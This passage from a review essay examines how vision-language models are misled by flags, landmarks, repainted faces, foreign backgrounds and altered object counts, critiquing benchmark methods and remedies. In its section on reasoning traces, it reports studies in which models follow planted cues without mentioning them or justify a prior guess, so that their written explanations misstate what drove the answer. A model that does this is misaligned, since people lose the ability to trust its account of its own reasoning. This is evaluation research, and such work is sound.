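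The scoring rule adds some noise because it counts an answer as correct if it appears, letter for letter, inside an accepted label. "The Philippines" would fail against the label "Philippines", while "Niger" would pass for Nigeria and "Oman" for Romania. The country list also separates Hong Kong and Taiwan from China, so a model that assigns a Hong Kong dish to China may get no credit. These quirks affect the plain and altered pictures alike, so the drops are more trustworthy than the absolute scores. They would distort the drops only if a flag changed how a model words its answer.

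The last column of the table is what Irawan and colleagues call distraction likelihood:

$$DL = P(\text{the answer names the planted country}\mid\text{the answer is wrong})$$

Across models and 11 world regions, the share of errors that follow the distractor has a correlation of −0.76 with country accuracy. If both numbers come from the altered pictures, some of this correlation is arithmetic, so it does not by itself show that a lack of knowledge makes a model easier to mislead. Suppose a model names some third country for 30% of pictures, whatever the flag. If it names the flag's country for another 10%, its accuracy is 60% and a quarter of its errors follow the flag. If it names the flag's country for 40%, its accuracy is 30% and 57% of its errors follow the flag. The two measures would then be correlated even among models that identified exactly the same plain items correctly. Accuracy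 on the plain items does not predict the difference between model families either. Qwen3-VL identifies far more of them correctly than InternVL3.5, yet a larger share of its errors follow the flag.

### What the image generator may have changed

The larger losses from blending are harder to interpret because the generator redraws the whole picture, including the dish. For garments, an image model first separates the clothing from the person wearing it. Irawan and colleagues state that the main object stays the same and only the background changes. Their evidence is a quality check on 130 images, about 5% of those generated, which they scored themselves from 1 to 5. The average was 4.49, with food the most realistic category and clothing the least. But the scoring guide covers lighting, perspective and visible editing, not whether an expert could still identify the dish. A realistic image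 of adobo could therefore score well even if the generator had changed the dish so that it was no longer quite adobo.

The errors suggest that this sometimes happened. Pasted landmarks lowered country accuracy by less than 4 points on average, while blended ones lowered it by 18. Some of the extra loss must come from the scenery, which places the whole dish in another country. Kim and colleagues also measured a large loss from added backgrounds. But if scenery were the only cause, the extra wrong answers should mostly name the country in the scenery. With landmarks from the farthest country, GPT-5 with high reasoning lost 13.6 points on the blended pictures, and only about 7.6% of its answers named the planted country. Wrong answers naming some other country rose from 33% to 39% of all answers with blended landmarks, but did not rise with pasted ones.

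A control could separate the two effects by having the generator redraw each item in a neutral setting, or in its own country, and asking the question again. ConfusedTourist has no such pictures, so the pasted versions are the cleaner evidence that a distractor alone can change an answer, and the 24.5-point loss from blending probably overstates the distractor's effect.

### Attention maps and reasoning traces

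Irawan and colleagues attribute the errors to a shift in attention. When a VLM writes a word, it gives each image token a weight and combines the tokens' information in proportion to those weights. Irawan and colleagues drew heat maps of these weights for Qwen3-VL-30B. They chose this model because its errors follow the distractor so consistently that the maps should be less noisy. That consistency also makes it a poor guide to GPT-5, whose errors are more varied.

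They then traced the model's attention to the image back to the prompt, where most of it came from a few text tokens: system tokens, words about geography, and some common function words. They report that accuracy rose and attention moved back to the item when they removed the suspect words. However, the new prompt also told the model to identify the item "based on the object itself, not from surrounding cues", and that instruction alone could explain the improvement. They give no accuracy figures for the test, only three examples. The new prompt corrected the model's answers for a dish and an instrument, but for a garment, the model named the right country under the old prompt and the wrong one under the new prompt. They describe the improvement as inconsistent.

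A heat map gives limited evidence about what caused an answer because it shows the model's attention weights but not its values, the content the model retrieves from each token. *Beyond Attention Maps* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two using pairs of medical scans of the same patient, one taken with a contrast agent and one without. Qwen3-VL and a medical model often answered correctly from the contrast scan and wrongly from the plain one, even though their attention maps for the two were very similar. The researchers then transferred either the weights or the values from one scan's processing to the other's. On liver scans that Qwen3-VL had got wrong, the better scan's weights raised accuracy by 22 points and its values raised it by 38. Attention therefore affected the answers, but the content at the attended places had a larger effect.

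Research on text models gives another reason for caution. *AnswerMap* (2026) recounts a 2019 finding that very different attention patterns can lead to the same prediction. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) concludes more generally that attention shows where a model sends information, not whether that information decided the answer.

The heat maps are hardly needed to show that flags cause errors. The altered picture differs from the original only in the corner where the flag was pasted, so something in that corner must cause the drop in accuracy. The pasted landmarks serve as a rough control. They have the same size limit but reduce accuracy far less, which rules out mere clutter as the main explanation. How the flag changes the answer inside the model remains open. Irawan and colleagues did not test the attention explanation, which would require lowering the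 attention weights on the flag's tokens, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the model names the right country again.

In a sample of Gemini's wrong answers, its reasoning usually started from the flag. For one garment, it considered West or Central Africa because of the wide sleeves and embroidery, then settled on the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of the flag. Landmarks had less influence, and Gemini sometimes dismissed them as unconnected with the object. When a flag and a landmark were from the same country, it treated the match as confirmation. In one case, it recognised the Romanian flag and the parliament building in Bucharest and called the blouse "definitely" Romanian.

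These traces fit the results, but a model's written explanation is weak evidence of what produced its answer. In geolocation, where a model must say where a photograph was taken, *GeoRC* (2026) reports that low-scoring models tend to name a place immediately and then use details of the scene to justify it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) describes models that reason towards the right answer and then abruptly switch to another.

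A model can also follow a cue without mentioning it. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested pictures of coloured shapes with added marks that endorsed a wrong answer. On 50 pictures that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without marks, it followed the marks 44 times, and its explanation mentioned no cue in 40 of those cases. When a written hint for the same wrong answer was added, the model followed it 49 times but left the cues unmentioned only 6 times. The model made more errors even as it mentioned the cues more often, so counting how often Gemini mentions a flag would not measure how much the flag influenced it. Prompting did not reliably help in this study either. Asking the model to list its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues left the number of errors on matched shape pictures unchanged, at 39 out of 40.

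### Regional losses and fallback countries

The losses varied by region. In its most thorough setting, GPT-5 lost more on items from Africa, Latin America, and the Middle East and North Africa than on items from elsewhere. Losses were relatively small for Southeast Asia, which Irawan and colleagues tentatively attribute to recent community projects that collect data from the region.

These regional losses are relative, meaning that the drop in score is divided by the original score. A 10-point drop is a quarter of the score for a region that starts at 40%, but an eighth for one that starts at 80%. If GPT-5 scored lower on African items to begin with, its relative loss there would be larger even if it lost the same number of points. The samples are also small. With 243 items across 53 countries, each country has fewer than five original items on average, so one or two dishes can change a country's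 shade on the map. The regional pattern is plausible, since a model should be easier to mislead about items it has learned less well, but these figures cannot establish it.

When GPT-5 was wrong and did not follow the distractor, it often chose India or China. If it had spread these errors evenly over 53 countries, each would have received about 1.9%. India received nearly five times that share and China more than three times. Irawan and colleagues suspect uneven training data, but real resemblance between items may also explain some of the excess. The test includes items from Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal, and a model that mistakes a Nepali dish for an Indian one may have correctly recognised the region's cooking. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to count how often the model chooses India for items from places with no similar cuisine.

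### Whether following the flag is a mistake

Flags are often good evidence of origin, because restaurants, recipe sites and festival stalls put them beside food to show where it comes from. Someone who had never seen adobo would do well to guess its country from the flag beside it. On this view, ConfusedTourist penalises models for a sensible inference by testing them only on cases where it fails.

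Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, shows when the guess is sensible. If the look of the item and the flag are independent sources of evidence about the country, then

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{item, flag})}{P(\text{planted}\mid\text{item, flag})}=\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{item})}{P(\text{planted}\mid\text{item})}\times\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{planted})}$$

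where "true" is the item's real country and "planted" is the country of the flag. Suppose that from the food alone a model gives the Philippines a probability of 60% and Brazil 10%, odds of 6 to 1. If Brazilian flags appear 20 times as often beside Brazilian dishes as beside Filipino ones, the odds become 6 to 20, and Brazil is now the better guess. A model that gave the Philippines 95% and Brazil 0.1% would keep its answer, because odds of 950 to 1 fall only to about 48 to 1.

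A model that reasoned in this way would be misled less often by flags from distant countries than by flags from neighbouring ones, whose foods are harder for it to tell apart. GPT-5 with high reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit this pattern, but Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell almost as far with the most distant flags as with the nearest, as though the flag outweighed nearly all its information about the food.

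Much of the flag-following in the better models also comes from gaps in knowledge. With a flag from the nearest country, GPT-5 with high reasoning named that country in about 38% of its answers, and its accuracy fell by 17 points. If a foreign flag never corrects a wrong answer, at most 17 of those 38 points come from pictures the model had answered correctly without the flag. The other 21 or more come from pictures it already got wrong, where the flag replaced one wrong guess with another.

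Other tests support the idea that models rely on context when the object itself gives weak evidence. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked four models whether certain objects were present in photographs. When the objects suited the scene, such as a baseball bat on a baseball field, the models' F1 scores, which penalize both missed and invented objects, were between 96 and 100. The scores fell to about 60 when the questions about the same photographs concerned objects that did not suit the scene, such as a vehicle on that field, or absent objects that would have suited it. There were only 50 questions of each kind, but the fall is very large. Relying on context gives nearly perfect results on ordinary scenes, which would explain why a model learns to do it. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) likewise found that context helps a model name an object that fits the scene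 and distracts it when the object does not.

ConfusedTourist tests only distracting cues and has no pictures with a matching flag, such as adobo beside the flag of the Philippines. If matching flags raised accuracy by as much as foreign flags lower it, the models would be using the flag as evidence, and the errors in the test would be a side effect of a useful strategy. If matching flags hardly helped, the test results would be stronger evidence of a flaw in the models.

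The answers to the plain photographs weaken this defence. GPT-4.1 named the right country for 65.0% of the plain pictures but only 31.3% of those with a neighbouring country's flag, so it lost at least half of the correct answers it had given from the object alone. Qwen3-VL-8B lost at least four fifths. Some of the original answers may have been narrow guesses, since the scores don't measure confidence. But the prompt asks where the item originally comes from, and on pictures a model could already answer, the flag only made its answers worse. The defence also assumes that flags appear with food as they do in ordinary web photographs. An attacker who chooses the flag breaks that connection, so a rule that works on those photographs gives no protection against an attack.

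Irawan and colleagues report no human baseline, so their results don't show whether people would do better. The nearest comparison comes from experiments with everyday objects in unsuitable scenes. Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, showed 12 people pictures for 80 milliseconds each and asked them to name the object in the foreground. They were right 77.4% of the time when the scene suited the object, such as a priest in a church, and 56.0% when it did not, such as a priest on a football field. In a second experiment, with grey pictures and objects of matched shape, accuracy was 63.0% and 49.7%. Telling people in advance where the object would appear did not remove the effect. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested an older image classifier on scenes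 from this line of research. Its accuracy fell by 27 points in unsuitable scenes, about twice the drop of 13 or 14 points in people.

Context therefore affects people too. But those viewers had less than a tenth of a second, while the VLMs had the whole picture and, in some settings, time to reason. The scenes also contained no flags, and naming a priest requires no specialist knowledge. To get a fair human baseline for ConfusedTourist, researchers would need to find people who can name an item's country from the plain photograph, then show them the same item beside a foreign flag with no time limit.

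## Changing the person or the background around a cultural object

In ordinary photographs, the person eating a dish and the street behind it are often from a different place than the dish, and unlike a flag, they are not meant to indicate a country. Changing them tests whether models are misled only by explicit signs of nationality or by surroundings in general.

### Repainting the person

In *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025) changed the apparent ethnicity of the person in a photograph and kept the cultural object the same. They used inpainting, in which an image generator redraws one region of a photograph. The change is answer-preserving, since kimchi is Korean whether an Asian woman or an African man is eating it. Their test set, MixCuBe, has about 2,500 images of food, festivals and clothing from five cultures.

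Across three models, accuracy fell by an average of 7.64%, but by only 2.04% when the new face resembled the original population. MixCuBe acknowledges that inpainting can leave visible artefacts and that the models may have seen the original photographs in training. Either problem should lower the score on any repainted picture, whatever the new face looks like, so the smaller drop works as a control. If the generator works equally well on all faces, these problems explain about 2 points of the drop and apparent ethnicity explains the rest.

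The largest drop in accuracy was for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on Azerbaijani clothing. Its accuracy fell 58 percentage points, from 79% to 21% on 33 images, or from about 26 correct answers to 7. Azerbaijan is a low-resource culture, meaning one with little material in the training data. GPT-4o's scores for South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States barely moved. A drop of 58 points is unlikely to be chance, but it is also the largest among many combinations of model, culture and category. It also casts doubt on the original 79%, because GPT-4o may have got many of those answers from the wearer's face.

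OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, so these figures are an early result and do not describe current models.

Pixel-distance certificates do not cover changes to the person or background. Repainting a 50-by-50-pixel face by 0.2 per color value changes the image by about 17 in ℓ2 distance. Replacing a background that fills 70% of the image, with an average change of 0.3 per value, changes it by about 97. Smoothing at σ = 1 could certify a radius of at most 3.8.

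### The same dish in front of a foreign street

The pictures of dishes in front of foreign streets in *World in a Frame* are part of CultureMix, a test with about 23,000 pictures of 247 dishes from 30 countries. Kim and colleagues asked models to name each dish and its country. The dishes appear in four conditions: alone on a white background, beside another dish, in front of a street or landmark, or with both another dish and a background. Each dish has 50 background pictures, ten for each of five continents.

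The table shows how often models named the right country.

| Model | Dish alone | With another dish | With a background | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 49.9% | 28.6% | 31.3% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 28.5% | 26.3% | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.2% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 12.4% |
| InternVL3-78B | 23.4% | 23.1% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.2% | 14.0% | 6.5% | 7.1% |
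| Average of all ten models | 26.1% | 25.2% | 12.2% | 14.6% |

Adding a background lowered the models' scores by an average of 14 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as a 14% drop. That is more than half of their original score. GPT-5's score fell by almost 24 points. Accuracy in naming the dish also fell by about half, from 17.0% to 8.7%, although the dish's name doesn't depend on the background. Adding a second dish caused an average drop of less than one point.

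Two of the ten models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, gave strange results. With a landmark behind a single dish, the 8B model named almost none of the 6,175 dishes correctly and the 32B model only 0.3%, but with a street behind the dish they named 6.7% and 8.6%. Both also did much better when a landmark picture contained two dishes. They may have named the landmark instead of the food, or something may have gone wrong in the run. Without these two models, the average drop in country accuracy is still about 13 points, so the main result does not depend on them.

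Wrong answers often matched the added element's origin. On average, 15% of predictions moved to the distractor's country and another 12% to a different country on its continent. The 15% is strong evidence that the distractor influenced predictions, because a random guess among 30 countries would rarely land on the distractor's country. The 12% is weaker evidence, because if about half of all answers change and the new ones spread evenly over five continents, roughly a tenth of all answers will land on the distractor's continent by chance.

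### Why backgrounds do more damage than other dishes

When a second dish was present, models kept 40% to 80% of their original answers, and about 20% moved towards the distractor. With a background, they kept only 20% to 40%, and about 40% moved. Kim and colleagues conclude that backgrounds give stronger cultural signals than food. This is plausible because a street or famous building often determines the country in a web caption, while a plate of noodles could come from many places.

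But the two conditions also differ in how the researchers made the pictures. They made each two-dish picture by joining two plain ones, which left the food unchanged. For the background pictures, an image generator merged the dish with the scene, put a table under it, and changed the view from overhead to a diner's angle. People checked the results and rejected pictures in which the food had changed, and 28% of the first batch failed. Even a picture that passed showed the dish from a new angle, which can make it harder to recognise. The researchers also told the model to name the food on the left in the two-dish pictures, but did not tell it to ignore the scenery in the background pictures.

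To control for clutter, Kim and colleagues replaced the second dish with an apple, a car, a pair of scissors or a teddy bear, none of which suggests a country. Compared with these objects, cultural distractors generally gave similar or lower accuracy and less consistent answers for Gemini. The researchers conclude that cultural signals drive the shifts.

The results for all ten models support this less well. The measure of inconsistency is entropy,

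$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of a dish's pictures for which the model names country $c$. It is zero if the model always names the same country. Average entropy was 0.20 for the plain dish, 0.58 with a neutral object and 0.65 with another dish. Most of the increase therefore occurs with a teddy bear too, and four of the ten models, including GPT-5, were less consistent with neutral objects than with foreign food.

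No similar control exists for backgrounds, where the loss is much larger. So, as with the blended flags, nobody can say how much of the 14-point loss comes from the foreign scene and how much from the new angle and the redrawing.

### When the surroundings match

Comparing backgrounds with one another avoids part of this problem, since the generator redrew the dish in all of them. Kim and colleagues sorted the pictures by whether the dish and the distractor came from the same country, the same continent or different continents. Accuracy was highest for the same country and lowest for different continents, and the order was the same for dishes and backgrounds, so the scene's location does affect accuracy.

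This is the opposite of what happened with pasted flags, where a neighbouring country's flag did more damage to GPT-5 than one from the other side of the world. The reason may be that a flag identifies a single country, while a street usually gives only a rough idea of the region. A neighbour's flag is hard to dismiss because the neighbour's food looks similar. A street on the right continent is evidence for the correct country and its neighbours, but a street on another continent is evidence against all of them.

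Unlike ConfusedTourist, CultureMix also tests whether matching cues help. For this test, Kim and colleagues collected 100 real photographs, each showing several dishes, half with dishes from one culture and half with dishes from different cultures. They marked each target dish with a red box and cropped the dishes out to test them alone. Average country accuracy was 69.4% for the cropped dishes, 76.3% beside food from the same culture, and 60.9% beside food from another.

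The two Qwen models account for most of the loss, dropping by 30 and 36 points in the mixed photographs. The other eight models averaged 69.4% when the dish appeared alone. Their average rose 9 points to 78.5% when the surrounding items came from the same culture, and fell about 2 points to 67.0% when the cultures were mixed. GPT-5 lost 13 points, from 87.7% to 75.0%, so the problem also affects strong models. The Qwen results may also reflect a failure to follow the red box. A model that named the wrong dish would still get the country right if everything on the table came from one culture.

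These figures support the view that models use surroundings as evidence, and that this evidence usually helps on natural photographs. They aren't conclusive, because the dishes in the single-culture set may have been easier, and the paper doesn't give separate scores for the cropped dishes from each set. The tests on real photographs also use only other dishes as distractors, so they don't show whether the much larger effect of backgrounds occurs in natural photographs.

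### Does knowing the dish protect the answer?

Kim and colleagues tested whether a knowledge gap caused all these errors. For each dish, they compared the entropy of a model's answers on the plain pictures, as a measure of confidence, with the share of answers that changed when a distractor was added. Answers generally changed more for dishes that a model had identified less consistently. However, they also changed a lot for several dishes with very consistent answers on the plain pictures, which suggests that a knowledge gap did not cause all the errors.

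The test is weaker than it looks because a model can be consistently wrong. Each dish has only four plain pictures, the original and three altered copies. If a model calls a Nepali dish Indian in all four, its answers have zero entropy, and the dish would count as well known.

The accuracy figures give better evidence. Every dish has the same weight in the plain and background conditions, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 48.7% to 25.0%, so at least 49% of its correct answers became wrong. Kim and colleagues' charts of individual predictions also show many more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. These were dishes whose country GPT-5 could name from the food alone. Weak knowledge makes a model easier to distract, but a model that knows enough to answer the plain question can still be misled by the scene (or, given the missing control, by a redrawn dish in a misleading scene).

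A distractor can even work because of what the model knows, since a model that can't tell Morocco from Germany has no reason to treat them differently. *Cultural Counterfactuals* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) tested whether backgrounds change a model's answers to questions about people. Howard, Su and Fraser generated images of people and used an image editor to place each person in real photographs of different countries, religious buildings, or richer and poorer settings, producing nearly 60,000 images. One question told the model that it had just hired the person for a tech job in San Francisco and asked how much it would pay them. The answer should not depend on where the photograph was taken.

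To separate the background's effect from that of the person's appearance, they compared each answer with the average for the same person:

$$\bar D_c=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\left(X_{s,c}-\bar X_s\right)$$

Here $X_{s,c}$ is the salary offered to person $s$ in country $c$, $\bar X_s$ is that person's average over all countries, and $S$ is the set of people. If the background did not affect the model's output, every country would score zero.

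Five of the eight open-weight models identified the background country at least 67% of the time. At least four of these five offered above-average salaries in front of scenes from each of Germany, the United States, France and China, and at least four offered below-average salaries for each of Brazil, India, Morocco and South Africa. On average, their offers were about $1,700 above the mean for Germany and $3,100 below it for Brazil. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the widest spread, at $5,300 above and $5,100 below. The three models that recognised the countries poorly showed no common pattern. One of them, LLaVA-1.6, offered less in front of American scenes.

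Howard and colleagues use the term "fairness through unawareness" for a model that shows no bias because it misses the cue. Their salary question involves no dish or garment, so failure to recognise an object cannot explain the result. The models have learned associations with the background and apply them to a question where they are irrelevant. In a related test with richer and poorer settings, the models also suggested higher rents for an apartment in a specified place when the background was wealthy. A model that discriminated against poorer people would more likely have suggested lower pay and higher rent for them. The background seems instead to shift the general price level the models assume, even though the prompt specifies the location.

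### Cultural knowledge in words and in pictures

The tests described so far required a model to identify a dish in one plain picture. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can still answer correctly about the same cultural fact when the question changes form. It has 21,782 multiple-choice questions in each of three formats, covering food, sport, holidays, family, education and work in 16 regions. In the original format, the model is given a region and must choose the item. In the reworded format, it is given the item and must choose the region. The model must also choose the region in the picture format, but the item's name is replaced with a phrase such as "this food" and a generated image of the item.

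Twelve VLMs averaged 54.0% on the original questions, 52.0% on the reworded ones and 69.8% on the pictures. Rewording changed some models' scores by more than the average, in both directions. GPT-4o fell from 69.6% to 63.4%, while three of the weaker models improved. The rewording also reverses the direction of the question and makes the answer options regions instead of items.

Tan and colleagues put more weight on consistency. On average, models answered both the reworded question and its picture version correctly only 42.2% of the time, which the researchers treat as a sign of fragile knowledge. Guessing explains most of this low figure. Each question has four options, so a model that scores 52% may know only about 36% of the answers and guess the others. If it also recognised in pictures everything it knew in words, knew some further items only from pictures, and guessed at random elsewhere,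 it would get both versions right about 44% of the time. The observed figure is only slightly lower, so these results do not show that models often know a fact in words but fail to recognise it in a picture.

The higher picture scores may depend on context. Tan and colleagues gave the image generator both the item's name and the region's, so the people, rooms and scenery probably match the region, and a model could identify it without recognising the item. They report that scores on these images were within 1.7% of scores on real photographs chosen by people, but real photographs usually contain matching surroundings too. Good results on pictures with consistent cues are compatible with the large losses in CultureMix, where the cues conflict.

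### High- and low-resource cultures

BLEnD-Vis also gives the clearest evidence on unequal coverage, because the same facts appear in both directions.

| Region | Item asked for (original) | Region asked for (reworded) | Region asked for (picture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9% | 77.4% | 80.9% |
| China | 61.9% | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| South Korea | 58.6% | 67.0% | 78.2% |
| Ethiopia | 43.8% | 37.5% | 64.7% |
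| Algeria | 50.7% | 36.8% | 53.3% |
| North Korea | 49.5% | 35.5% | 55.5% |

Models scored 15 points higher on the United States than on North Korea when asked for the item, and 42 points higher when asked for the region. A difference in knowledge alone cannot explain why the gap nearly triples, because the underlying facts did not change. Tan and colleagues suggest that models default to high-resource regions when they are unsure of an item's origin. Such guesses widen the gap because they are right only for the American items. ConfusedTourist and CultureMix also ask for the country, so the same effect could influence their results.

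Some apparent gaps in knowledge on CultureMix may be errors in the answer key. It labels karaage (Japanese) as Kenyan, khachapuri (Georgian) as Sudanese, and edikang ikong (Nigerian) as German. A model that names the right country is marked wrong. Such labels make the scores themselves too low. Several are for African countries with only four to ten dishes each, so the apparent weakness on African food is less certain. The doubtful labels matter less for the drops in score when the surroundings change, because those compare the same dishes under the same labels.

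MixCuBe's contrast between Azerbaijan and the better-covered cultures is consistent with this, as is the fallback on India and China in ConfusedTourist. None of these studies counted how often each culture appears in a model's training data. "High-resource" is usually a judgement based on something else, which in CultureMix is how much text exists in a country's language.

### Three remedies

Kim and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the background's influence on two small open models, Ovis2.5-9B and InternVL3-8B. The first was an instruction to focus on the target dish, and the second was an instruction to reason step by step. The third was fine-tuning, or further training, on about 5,000 CultureMix pictures, which showed each dish first alone, then beside another dish, then with a background, and finally with both.

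| Model and remedy | Accuracy, dish alone | Accuracy, with a background | Accuracy, with both | Entropy, with a background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-9B, none | 13.9% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 3.34 |
| Instruction | 16.7% | 6.0% | 6.1% | 3.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.3% | 6.6% | 6.7% | 3.60 |
| Fine-tuning | 15.3% | 8.6% | 9.0% | 2.52 |
| InternVL3-8B, none | 11.1% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 3.77 |
| Instruction | 9.7% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 3.77 |
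| Step-by-step reasoning | 9.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.97 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.7% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 2.76 |

Only fine-tuning brought statistically significant gains. It raised accuracy on pictures with a background by about half for Ovis and nearly doubled it for InternVL3. Accuracy on pictures of a dish alone hardly changed. Those scores move in steps of 1.4 points, which is consistent with a test set of about 72 pictures and would mean that Ovis got one more right and InternVL3 one fewer. The results suggest that fine-tuning made the models less sensitive to the background without teaching them much about food.

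After fine-tuning, Ovis was still wrong on more than 91% of the background pictures and InternVL3 on almost 96%. With error rates this high, the fall in entropy mostly means that the models repeat the same wrong answer more often.

Instructions and step-by-step reasoning did little to help. Reasoning made both models' answers less consistent, and Kim and colleagues found that when it introduced new errors, it often increased reliance on the background. In their supplementary results for the larger InternVL3-38B, the instruction barely changed accuracy with a background (4.1% before, 4.2% after), while accuracy with both another dish and a background fell from 5.2% to 1.7%. Howard and colleagues also report mixed results from a prompt meant to reduce bias.

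It is unknown whether fine-tuning would help outside CultureMix. Kim and colleagues kept the test dishes out of training, so the gain extends to unseen dishes. But they balanced the countries across the training and test sets, so the test had no new cultures. Both sets also used the same 50 background photographs, so the models may have learned to ignore those particular streets and landmarks instead of backgrounds in general. The test also didn't include flags, repainted faces or any other kind of change absent from training. Earlier work gives reason to doubt that the gain would extend to such changes, since training on recoloured pictures protected Hosseini and Poovendran's classifier only against recolouring.

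Another approach would be to remove the background before asking the question, as researchers have also tried in counting tasks. CultureMix's results on plain pictures suggest that perfect removal would bring GPT-5 back from 25.0% to about 48.7% at most, a far larger gain than fine-tuning gave the small models. But the system would have to know in advance which part of the picture the question is about, and it would lose the benefit of matching surroundings in ordinary photographs.

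## Familiar objects with an unfamiliar number of parts

Adding a fifth leg to a photographed dog changes the correct answer but keeps the surroundings familiar, the reverse of the flag and background tests. When asked how many legs such a dog had, the leading models of 2025 almost always answered four. In both kinds of test, the wrong answer is the one the rest of the picture suggests. Tramèr and colleagues would call such a model too invariant, and even an edit small enough to fit inside a certified ball can expose the fault.

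Researchers tested models on pictures that defy common sense before anyone concentrated on counting. WHOOPS! (2023) used synthetic pictures, HallusionBench (2024) used yes-or-no questions about 181 hand-edited pictures, and ViLP (2025) used 600 generated ones. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, object that the questions in such tests often steer the model towards the wrong answer, which makes it unclear how much of the error comes from the picture. Some of the questions lack a clear answer. One ViLP question asks which animal in the picture stores fat in its humps, and the picture shows a horse with humps, which is arguably no longer a horse. A question about the number of legs can be worded neutrally and have a single correct answer.

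### A fourth stripe on a three-stripe logo

Vo and colleagues built a test, VLMBias, around such questions. They used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 well-known animals, which gave three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They also used one to make logos, such as an Adidas-like one with four stripes. For flags, chess positions and game boards, they wrote code that changed one element, such as a star or a row. The set also has optical illusions, some redrawn so that the famous answer is false, and grids of dice-like cells in which one cell breaks the pattern. It contains 464 different pictures, each at three resolutions, for a total of 1,392 images.

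Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. All five first scored 100% on questions about 66 unaltered pictures, so they could identify the subjects and give the usual counts. On the main set, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted.

| Task | Correct answers | Predicted wrong answers |
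|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The averages understate the effect on familiar objects because they include the illusions and the grids. The illusions come with yes-or-no questions, and half of the pictures show the original illusion, for which the well-known answer is right. The grids were new, so the expected wrong answer comes from the neighbouring cells rather than from knowledge of the world. On the five tasks that alter a familiar count, the models were right 9% of the time and gave the usual count 87% of the time.

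Some of these tasks are also hard. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and no model gave a correct answer for any of the altered Go boards. A model that cannot count 20 lines might reasonably guess the standard 19, so its answer would match the predicted wrong one even if it had tried to count. Difficulty with counting does not explain the errors on the animals, because the correct answer is always three or five. Vo and colleagues showed these pictures to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. With two seconds, people counted the legs of the altered animals correctly 93.75% of the time. With 0.2 seconds, they were correct only 50% of the time, and about a third of all their answers were the predicted wrong ones, so people appear to take the same shortcut when they have barely seen the picture.

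Changing the form of the question did not help the models much. When asked whether a subject was the normal version (for instance, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?"), they answered correctly for about 25% of the altered pictures. When Vo and colleagues put the original animal and the altered one side by side and asked whether both had the same number of legs, the models detected the difference in only 12% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

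Removing the background had a much larger effect. Vo and colleagues isolated the object to be counted in the photographs, and in the diagrams they removed the surroundings or replaced them with something very different. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and wrong answers that gave the usual count fell from 75.70% to 35.12% of the total, so the context causes many of the errors. But other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, which means that roughly half of the answers that moved away from the usual count were still wrong.

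Longer reasoning shows a similar pattern. On the questions that Vo and colleagues analysed, the reasoning models' accuracy rose to about 40% as their reasoning got longer, then declined, while the share of usual answers kept falling. The researchers call the decline overthinking, but the models chose how long to reason, so they may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures. The opposite problem was also common, with o3 answering 36% of the questions without any reasoning.

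### A prior or poor counting

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a better-controlled test. It has 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects, from parrots and cars to the Starbucks logo. An image generator first drew each subject with the usual number of some part, then edited the picture to change only that number, for example by giving a car six wheels. People checked every pair. In the main version, the model chooses among four numbers, including the usual count and the one shown.

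Across 16 models, accuracy averaged 91.6% on the usual pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. So for at least 42 of every 100 pairs, the average model was right about the usual picture and wrong about the altered one. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored highest on the usual pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. The only two closed models tested, Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, both did worse on the altered pictures than the best open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 64.6%.

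People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. These scores are somewhat inflated because they use the majority answer of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. The participants had also passed a qualifying round in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew what to expect. Still, the scores show that the parts are visible and the questions have clear answers.

The design helps distinguish errors caused by a knowledge prior from errors caused by poor counting in two ways. Alzahrani and colleagues kept most counts small because earlier studies found that VLMs count less accurately as the number of objects grows. The two pictures in each pair also share their viewpoint, lighting and background, so a blurry or cluttered scene cannot explain why a model fails on only one of them.

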